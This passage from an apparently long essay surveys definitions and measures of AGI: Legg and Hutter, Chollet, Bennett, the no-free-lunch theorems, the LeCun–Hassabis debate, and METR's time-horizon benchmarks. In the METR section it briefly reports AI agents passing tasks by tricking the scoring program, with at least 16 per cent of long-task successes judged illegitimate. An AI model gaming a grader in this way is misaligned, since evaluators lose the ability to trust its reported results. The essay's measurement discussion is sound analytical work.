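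Test designers can also choose problems for which the choice of reference machine matters less. The C-test uses a letter series only if all the rules of nearly minimal length agree on the next letter. It rejects a, b, b, c, c, because "the nth letter n times" continues with c, while "one a, then every other letter twice" continues with d. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, keeps this requirement but uses large language models as the reference machines. A program is then an instruction in ordinary language, and its length depends on how improbable its words are under the model. For the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, the program could be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". In a trial with twelve language models, the difficulty calculated in this way had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success, so the models tended to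 do worse on problems with a higher calculated difficulty. The measure still depends on the choice of machine, and language models favour patterns that are simple in terms of human culture. This gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure free of any particular culture or species.

Some critics reject the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in a wide range of environments but finds no good reason to give simple ones more weight. Without Occam's razor, the formula needs other weights, which people could also dispute.

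### Adapting with limited knowledge and resources

AIXI has unlimited time and memory, but Pei Wang, an AI researcher who developed a reasoning system called NARS, includes limits on both in his definition of intelligence. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (Xu and Ren, 2022) quotes his view that intelligence is the capacity of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Adapting means using past experience to predict the future and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands.

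Xu and Ren explain that "insufficient" covers three conditions. The system is finite, so it cannot store everything or think for ever. It is open, meaning its makers did not specify the content of its tasks before they built it. It works in real time, so a new task can interrupt one already under way. By this definition, a program that finds every answer by searching through an infinite memory is not intelligent, however good its answers are.

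Legg and Hutter disagreed, arguing that if limits on resources are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If a new kind of computer removed those limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We would not call a rat more intelligent than a person because it solved the same problems with a smaller brain. Legg and Hutter were even willing to give a high score to a machine that looked up every action in a table too large to build in practice, provided it did well in a wide range of environments.

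All real machines are finite, so the two definitions conflict mainly over hypothetical ones. Their more practical difference is in how they treat efficiency. Legg and Hutter's measure gives equal scores to two systems that earn the same rewards, even if one needs a data centre and the other only a laptop. They thought efficiency well worth pursuing, but as a separate goal. Wang's definition makes efficiency central, but has no formula for measuring how much better the laptop system is.

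Xu and Ren proposed a way to test for adaptation of roughly this kind. They wanted to avoid what they call the trap of developers' experience, in which developers who have already seen a problem build their own solution into the system, so its success reflects their intelligence rather than the system's. Their test would use an artificial world where a computer generates the laws of cause and effect at random. Some of the laws keep changing, and experience of the real world is of little use. The score would combine how quickly the system's performance rises, how high it gets and how far it drops when the laws change. Xu and Ren published only a design, but the best-known definition of AGI based on learning starts from the same problem.

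### Chollet and the price of skill

We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they must have used general abilities to learn the game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that this inference fails for machines, because developers can give a system as much skill as they want without making it any better at learning.

Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice data. An engineer who solves a type of IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program has shown intelligence, but Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. As an example of the second method, a program could store millions of situations from a video game with the right move for each, and respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one.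 With enough examples it could master any game, but its ability to handle anything unlike those examples would not have improved.

Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

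Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers a chosen scope of tasks. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as a solution, and ω is the value that people place on reaching it. A curriculum C is one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that lead the system to a solution, so a system that learns a task only some of the time scores lower.

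The fraction at the end measures efficiency. Its three quantities are all proportions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task:

- P, for priors, is the share that the system has before it starts to practise. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
- E, for experience, is the share that it gains from practice, counting only what is relevant and new to the system.
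- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that neither the initial system nor the simplest perfect solution to the practice examples contains.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and, in this simple case, the three shares add up to the whole. Two systems each start with 200 of the bits. The first gets 300 more from practice and has to work out the remaining 500 by itself, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The second gets 700 from practice and has to work out only 100, so its fraction is 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.11. Both end up equally good at the task, but the first scores nine times as high. A third system, whose programmers wrote in the whole solution, has nothing left to work out and scores zero.

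Forgetting also lowers a system's score. Suppose the first system is the office assistant that loses its memory every night, and its training lasts five days. The same filing rules are new to it each morning, so E grows from 0.3 to 1.5 over the week, and the fraction falls from 1 to 0.29. Unlike Burnell and colleagues' profile, Chollet's formula has no separate score for memory.

Chollet's idea of generalisation difficulty also sets him apart from Legg and Hutter on simplicity. Suppose a system sees two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", the rule fails. A program that stores both old points and gives each new point the label of the nearer one is longer, but it gets the answer right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain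 future takes a longer program than summarising the past, and that a system which finds only the simplest rule for its data will do well only when nothing unexpected happens.

He arranges systems on a scale according to the surprises they can handle.

| Degree of generalisation | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations that its makers fully worked out in advance | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility |
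| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks | A robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People, and possibly other intelligent species |

In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not got beyond local generalisation. His scale takes account of what the developers knew as well as what the system knew. A photograph can be new to a classifier even though the developers prepared the classifier for that kind of photograph. Developer-aware generalisation is Chollet's term for a system's ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developers have encountered, and he wants tests of general intelligence to measure this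 ability.

The formula is no easier to use than Legg and Hutter's, because it also relies on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet accepts that measuring everything a system already knows is impractical. He recommends comparing systems with similar prior knowledge and seeing which needs less practice to reach the same standard on the same tasks. For comparisons with people, the shared knowledge should be what humans are apparently born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. He designed the ARC puzzles to meet these conditions. Hernández-Orallo objects that the formula plays "no operative role" in them, since people have written most of the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by human results.

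It also matters when practice is taken to begin. A chatbot that learns a new board game from one page of rules has had very little experience of that game, but it may have read thousands of other rulebooks during training, and everything useful in them counts towards P. A person's earlier games count in the same way. Whether the chatbot learns more efficiently than the person therefore depends on how much each already knew, which nobody knows how to estimate precisely.

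The formula also leaves out how much computation a system uses. A system that tries a million candidate solutions to a puzzle scores the same as one that finds the answer at once, if both started with the same knowledge and had the same practice. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added, and says he chose information because it was the most useful guide for research at the time. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion comes down to it. Chollet doesn't claim that it does, and offers his definition as a useful one among many that may be valid.

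### Software and the body that runs it

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett calls the measures of Legg, Hutter and Chollet "highly subjective" because they treat intelligence as a property of software, and software does nothing until something runs it. For example, a program that steers a robot across a room will drive it into a wall if a technician swaps the wires to its left and right wheels. Bennett writes the outcome as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that interprets it and f₃ is the world, including the people who decide whether it has succeeded. He argues that nobody can judge the outcome from f₁ alone.

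Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances that meet in the pineal gland. In his view, AI theorists have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. His main evidence is Leike and Hutter's result, which he discusses at more length in an earlier paper, *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). If the choice of machine can make almost any software look intelligent or unintelligent, then a score for software alone means little.

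Legg and Hutter's definition offers a partial answer because its agent need not be software. They say it could even be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. A tester could therefore score the whole robot, including its wires, and a robot with swapped wires would be a different agent with a different score. Scoring the whole robot accounts for its body, but the weights given to environments still depend on the reference machine.

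Chollet's scores could also change with the choice of universal machine, because he assumes a fixed one and the lengths of programs on it enter his measures of priors (P), experience (E) and generalisation difficulty (GD). Bennett says that Chollet's theory equates simplicity with generality, but this is truer of Legg and Hutter's, given Chollet's warning about the simplest rule. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet never hoped for a single absolute scale. He ties his measure to tasks that people care about and considers that human frame of reference necessary, partly because he thinks human intelligence is specialised.

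Bennett's definition treats software, hardware and surroundings as one system. If system A can complete every task that B can and others too, A is more adaptable, and an AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He also replaces Occam's razor with the rule that a system should choose the "weakest" policy that fits the known examples, meaning the one that rules out the fewest other possibilities, even if a shorter one exists. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, this rule improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing the simplest policy.

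This removes the Turing machine, but the definition still depends partly on a choice. Bennett's proof that the weakest policy is the best choice assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and it applies within a fixed "abstraction layer", the finite vocabulary in which a particular body or computer can represent the world. He sees the vocabulary as a physical fact about the system, not a convention chosen by a theorist. But to compare two systems with different bodies, somebody still has to decide which tasks to set them. If each can do something the other can't, the definition doesn't rank them.

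## Can any intelligence be fully general, and are human beings?

A fully general system would remove the ranking problem in Bennett's definition, because it could do everything any other system could. Some researchers think such a system is impossible and that people only seem to come close to being one. Their mathematical argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s.

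### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose each of three inputs, A, B and C, has a right answer of yes or no. A learner sees the answers for A and B and has to guess the answer for C. A function is a complete set of answers, so there are eight possible functions.

The table below compares two learners, a copier and a contrarian. If A and B have the same answer, the copier guesses that C has it too. If A and B differ, the copier guesses yes. The contrarian always guesses the opposite of the copier.

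| A | B | C | Copier's guess for C | Contrarian's guess for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes, right | no, wrong |
| yes | yes | no | yes, wrong | no, right |
| yes | no | yes | yes, right | no, wrong |
| yes | no | no | yes, wrong | no, right |
| no | yes | yes | yes, right | no, wrong |
| no | yes | no | yes, wrong | no, right |
| no | no | yes | no, wrong | yes, right |
| no | no | no | no, right | yes, wrong |

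Each learner is right in four of the eight rows. No other rule would do better, because the rows come in pairs with the same answers for A and B but opposite answers for C. Any guess about C is therefore right in one row of the pair and wrong in the other.

Now suppose that the only possible functions are constant ones, which give the same answer for all three inputs. This leaves the first and last rows. The copier is always right and the contrarian is always wrong. Neither learner has changed, but the copier's assumption about the world is now true.

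The learners have the same spread of scores as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal at breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each day from the days before. Each rule is right on all three days in one history, wrong on all three in another, wrong once in three histories and wrong twice in the other three.

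Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that, averaged over all possible functions, any two learning algorithms are equally accurate on inputs outside their training data, at least when an answer is simply right or wrong. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, in which an algorithm tries options one at a time to find the best. One example is looking for the lowest point in a landscape by measuring the height at one spot after another. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that heads downhill does no better than one that heads uphill, because in most landscapes the height at one spot is no guide to the height at the next. A method that beats random search on some landscapes must do worse, on average, on the rest.

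The No Free Lunch result also applies to procedures for choosing algorithms. In cross-validation, researchers hold back part of their data, try several algorithms on it and keep the most accurate one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a scientist who does this with one who keeps the least accurate algorithm. It is hard to construct a function for which the second scientist does better, but if each function is weighted by the size of the win, the functions that favor the second scientist have the same total weight as those that favor the first.

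A learner can therefore beat chance only if it starts with assumptions that suit the problems it meets. Machine-learning researchers call these assumptions an inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives an example of how easy they are to overlook. A function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits the same three observations and is 9 when x is 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and exactly as many of them return 9 for 0 as return 0. We prefer the obvious rule because we expected rules to be simple before we saw any of the numbers.

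Wolpert's theorem does not show that broad competence is impossible in our world. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, argues that researchers often cite the theorem to support the claim that one model can't be the best at everything, when it is about the need for assumptions. One learner could be the best at every problem anyone will ever face, provided its assumptions suited all of them. For example, the copier would be the best learner if all functions were constant.

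Much therefore depends on counting all functions equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who build on earlier critics, argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. However many examples the learner has seen, the next answer is still equally likely to be yes or no, so all learners tie. Wolpert denies that he ever recommended equal weights as a description of the world. He argues that unequal weights don't by themselves favour any particular algorithm. If the only functions that occurred were yes-yes-no and no-no-yes, the weights would be very unequal, and the contrarian would always win. To justify the copier, we have to know which functions are more likely to occur in the world.

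Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert still hasn't justified starting from equal weights. They keep the weaker claim that, for any rule that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. This claim doesn't depend on equal weights, and it is enough to rule out a learner that is good at every logically possible task.

### Structure in real problems

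Real problems may tend to be simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, the same measure Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. Random data can rarely be compressed much, since at most one bit string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues found that real data sets compress well, even when the compressed size includes the model and the code needed to unpack the data.

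Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether one kind of model could exploit this structure in unrelated fields. They used convolutional networks, which engineers designed for pictures and which look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained small networks on these pictures. Neighbouring pixels in them have no special connection, but the networks still predicted new cases well. They also calculated an upper limit on the error rate for new cases from the networks' training errors, the simplicity of their solutions and the number of examples, and the actual error rates came close to that limit.

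Language models also lean toward simplicity. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number series that needed longer formulas. It could have learned this preference from human writing, but Goldblum and colleagues found that untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2, with random weights, also generated simple, repetitive short sequences far more often than complicated ones.

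If real problems and neural networks both tend towards simplicity, one kind of network can do well in many fields. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that a preference for simple functions gives no advantage on average over all functions, but can do much better than chance when the true function is simpler than it might have been. The history of the field fits this account, since researchers used to build separate kinds of program for text and images, and the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, now handles both. However, Goldblum and colleagues don't regard transformers as universal, because a standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of input and so can't carry out some short programs that would solve a problem perfectly.

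*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a later paper, accepts the findings of these experiments but questions what they justify. It asks what the simplicity is relative to, since the length of a program depends on the reference machine, and why we should expect simple rules to keep working. Past success can't answer the second question. Even if simple rules have worked on a hundred problems, the next problem is an unseen case like input C, and the same counting argument applies to it.

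The paper illustrates this with a toy model of evolution, in which each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day brings one number, and every creature whose function gives the wrong answer dies. After three days, all the survivors are right about three numbers. If the first generation contained every function in equal proportions, only one in nineteen of these survivors lives through the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Evolution can do better than chance only if some functions were more common at the start, as simple ones probably were in the chemistry from which life began.

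*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise treats the preference for simple functions as a special assumption about which models are good. It argues that calling the preference "Occam's razor" makes it look like a neutral principle of method.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* replaces simplicity with accessibility. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it from all the information we already have. The text of *Hamlet* is accessible to anyone with an internet connection, because a short command will fetch it, but next year's share prices are not. The paper proves that if a learner weights every program by its accessibility, another predictor can do much better only if its code already contains information about the answers. No realistic alternative will therefore do much better than the learner, though the learner may still predict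 badly. No computer can run the learner exactly, so a real system could at best approximate it.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that anyone who defines AGI as the ability to learn in general is assuming something about which tasks will come up, whether they say so or not. No AGI could learn every logically possible task, but that doesn't rule out one that could learn every task that arises in our world. How close people come to that is a separate question.

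### Are people general?

In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, people are not general if a machine can learn even one task that no person can. Yampolskiy's examples include programs that estimate a speaker's face from their voice, work out passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. To show that a task is beyond people, he suggests estimating how fast a person could learn it and checking whether a 120-year lifetime would be enough.

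He also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and LeCun imagines a surgeon reconnecting them in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun thinks it would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. Connections in the visual cortex are mostly local and depend on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene. In the terms of the no-free-lunch theorems, the brain has an inductive bias that no longer fits its input.

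Nobody has performed the operation, and LeCun claims only that it would make sight worse, not impossible. Goldblum and colleagues' networks also had a built-in preference for local patterns, and they coped with tables without such patterns, though predicting airline delays is a much simpler task than seeing.

LeCun thinks people overlook such limits because they can't imagine tasks outside their own comprehension, so they seem general to themselves. Yampolskiy makes the same point about IQ tests, which contain only tasks that people can do. This explains why we might miss our limits, but it is not evidence of how many there are or how much they matter.

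Probably nothing can meet Yampolskiy's definition. If "anything" includes every logically possible task, Sterkenburg and Grünwald's weaker claim applies to machines as much as to people, because any learner has some task at which another would do better. An AI can't avoid this by containing many algorithms and choosing between them, as Yampolskiy thought it could. A procedure for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, as in Wolpert's example of the two scientists, so the theorems cover it too. If "anything" means only tasks that arise in practice, Yampolskiy's examples do include things that an unaided person can't learn. But people wrote the programs that do them, so whether people are general depends on whether we judge them with their tools, and Yampolskiy judges them without computers.

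LeCun had long objected to the name AGI. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that Meta, his employer at the time, preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". The argument became public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that our sense of being general is an illusion. As evidence, he said that people play chess badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore enough sequences of moves.

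Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a system's design can still be general, because in theory the system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. On chess, he thought it mattered more that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

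Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but think it would make little difference if they were, because finite memory, time and attention would still limit people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The fraction of possible problems that people can solve is certainly tiny. For example, a rule might sort black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels into two groups. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such pictures, or about 10³⁰, so a complete list of the answers would have more entries than a human body has atoms. Most of the possible rules have no description much shorter than the list, so no person or machine could learn them, and nobody would have a use for them. The argument shows that people are not universal, but Hassabis had not claimed that they were, and the same limit applies to any computer that anyone could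 build.

Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness, because it makes too many things general. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. It can run any program that fits in its memory, but somebody has to supply the program, whereas a learner has to find it for itself. It is also not strictly true that a computable system could learn anything computable. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* describes the obstacle, which Hilary Putnam raised in 1963. For any computable learner that predicts a series of noughts and ones, a second program can run the same learner and always write the opposite of its prediction. The resulting series is computable, and the learner gets every digit wrong however long it practises. If the brain is an approximate Turing machine, some series would defeat it in the same way. Because each series depends on the exact workings of the learner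 it defeats, this objection counts against Hassabis's literal claim but hardly at all against the broad competence he had in mind.

People can learn chess but can't play it as well as a machine, so LeCun's example concerns how well people perform rather than the range of things they can learn. The nerve-fibre experiment and Yampolskiy's programs are better evidence about range. Fast Company (2025) reports a similar objection from LeCun's critics, who say that people can be generalists, especially compared with something like a calculator, without being the best at every task.

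The two men agreed more about the AI of the time than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called the systems of the day "nowhere near" it. They disagreed mainly about what "general" should be compared with. People are general compared with a chess engine or a calculator, because they can learn many things that evolution never prepared them for, but neither people nor anything else is general compared with everything that is computable.

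### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to give up the word "general" and aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). They define an SAI as a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They require no particular design but favour systems that learn from unlabelled data, build an internal model of how the world works, and can plan with it.

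Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation is partly practical. AlphaFold made major progress on protein structures with a design and training data aimed at that one problem. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks require conflicting changes to the same weights. They therefore expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse at each than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts. Some large models already work this way, sending different inputs to different groups of weights.

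Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions that cover everything computable. They restate it in terms of energy, arguing that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This is a separate argument, because Wolpert and Macready counted only how many options an algorithm tries and ignored its running time. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, although Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can help each other. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments suggest that many real tasks do share structure.

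Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject existing definitions of AGI for failing at least one of these tests. SAI should have to pass the same tests.

SAI avoids the energy objection because the system can learn each task when it comes up, so it doesn't have to master every task in advance. But the same defence works for any definition based on learning, including Hassabis's. In other ways SAI is more demanding than the definitions it would replace. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to match a well-educated adult, whereas an SAI must be able to surpass people at everything they do, including minor skills such as yodelling. The SAI paper's abstract has a milder requirement, "anything important that we can do", which would probably exclude yodelling.

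It is also unclear how one system could be so adaptable if specialists always perform better. The most natural reading is that a single learning method produces many specialists, such as one for proteins and another for laundry. The method itself would then have the breadth that other writers call generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that it is inconsistent to use the word "general" in defining a limited set of tasks. SAI meets this test because its name doesn't contain the word, and most of the definitions they reject would also meet it if renamed. They expect this reply, and answer that the word matters when it describes the goal of a whole field, because the belief that people are general leads researchers to aim at imitating them. This is a fair criticism of definitions that stop at human abilities. SAI does better by including useful tasks that no person can do, but it still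 takes human performance as its standard for all other tasks.

The third test is the hardest for SAI to meet. Goldfeder and colleagues chose speed of learning so that testers would not need an endless list of tasks, but testers still have to measure speed on particular tasks. Among tasks outside human ability, SAI includes only those that have "utility", a term they admit they have not defined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument.

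The utility assigned to each task can decide which system performs better. Suppose that system A learns nine tasks in an hour each but needs 100 hours for a tenth, while system B needs 10 hours for every task. If all ten tasks count equally, B is slightly faster, averaging 10 hours to A's 10.9. If the tenth task has only 1 per cent of the total utility, A's average falls to about 2 hours, but if it has half, A's average rises to about 50. Choosing the utilities means choosing a distribution of tasks, and *The Relativity of AGI* finds that every claim about general learning contains a hidden choice of this kind.

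Speed also needs a definition, because a company could halve the hours its system takes by doubling its hardware, without the system learning any more from each example. Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for what it already knows about a task. The speed measure includes no such penalty, so if developers secretly trained a system on the test tasks, it would appear to adapt to them almost instantly.

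## Does AGI mean matching people or overcoming human limits?

Most definitions of AGI, including Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal, use people as the yardstick. But people also imagine AGI as free of the human brain's limits, able to work without tiring, attend to thousands of things at once and do well at tasks for which evolution left people badly equipped. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, includes both ideas. In the abstract, Majeed requires an AGI to replicate human intelligence in almost every domain with virtually no retraining. In the introduction, he looks forward to a machine that thinks "without tiring, retiring, and breaks", as fast as the technology permits.

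Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, expect AGI to exceed human limits unless someone prevents it, because human memory, speed and biases come from biology and nothing automatically imposes them on a machine. They consider this dangerous and suggest deliberately building those limits into AGI.

Other writers define AGI only by human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues require the abilities of a well-educated adult, and Nilsson required acceptable work in ordinary jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described a model that can do everything a person can at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, quotes this forecast and argues that hardly anyone has tried to list what people do. No individual could meet Amodei's standard,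 but some person has met each part of it.

None of these definitions requires a system to be free of human limits, though such freedom may help it meet the one in OpenAI's charter, which uses the word "outperform". Suppose a system does office work exactly as well and as fast as a clerk. It can run for all 168 hours of the week while the clerk works 40, so it finishes more than four times as much. It outperforms the clerk per week but not per hour, and the charter doesn't specify which comparison to use.

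### Endurance

During the Second World War, radar operators searching for submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps, one every second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps at once, which it did now and then. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each half-hour after that.

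The volunteers knew the rule and could see the pointer, so lack of skill can't explain the decline. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the later research in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and argued against boredom as the explanation. People rate such tasks as very demanding, and blood flow in their brains falls as they get worse at spotting signals.

An AI model has nothing like this. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so it applies the same calculation to the ten-thousandth X-ray as to the first, as long as each X-ray starts a new session. There is some evidence that this helps with dull work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported success rates for the work its researchers hand over to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using a computer. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half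 of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded in 79 per cent of the jobs that consisted of monitoring a training run, the nearest modern equivalent of watching Mackworth's clock. They did considerably worse at launching the runs, and they completed only 25 per cent of the jobs that involved writing software to serve models to users.

This kind of stamina counts for little in definitions of AGI. The speed tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use are simple timed tasks. Burnell and colleagues include attention among their ten abilities. A tireless system would beat nearly everyone on a two-hour attention test, but that would improve only one part of its profile. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up rewards, so stamina counts only in environments that last long enough to need it.

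Long jobs are harder for AI systems when each step depends on earlier ones, because the system can't start afresh every few seconds. Researchers can measure how far AI systems get with such jobs.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, grades tasks by how long a skilled person takes to do them. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and does not mean that the system works alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it.

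METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This kind of average reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. The AI system tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by tricking the scoring program. METR then fits a curve to the results, which in simplified notation is

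P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, P(t) is the system's chance of success, h is its 50 per cent horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the system succeeds at 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, 67 per cent of four-hour tasks and 33 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore two hours, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

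The estimates below come from METR. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists most of them.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the original ChatGPT | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
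| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Probably 16 hours or more |

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months.

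The growth is better established than any single figure in the table. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the upper limit was difficult to find because the model solved so many of the hardest tasks. In January the set contained 31 tasks longer than eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in the January revision, although the model was the same. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it couldn't measure reliably above 16 hours.

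ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating also complicates the results, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

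Equal multiples of human time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are almost equally hard for machines. A system whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

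METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

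### Benchmark hours and working hours

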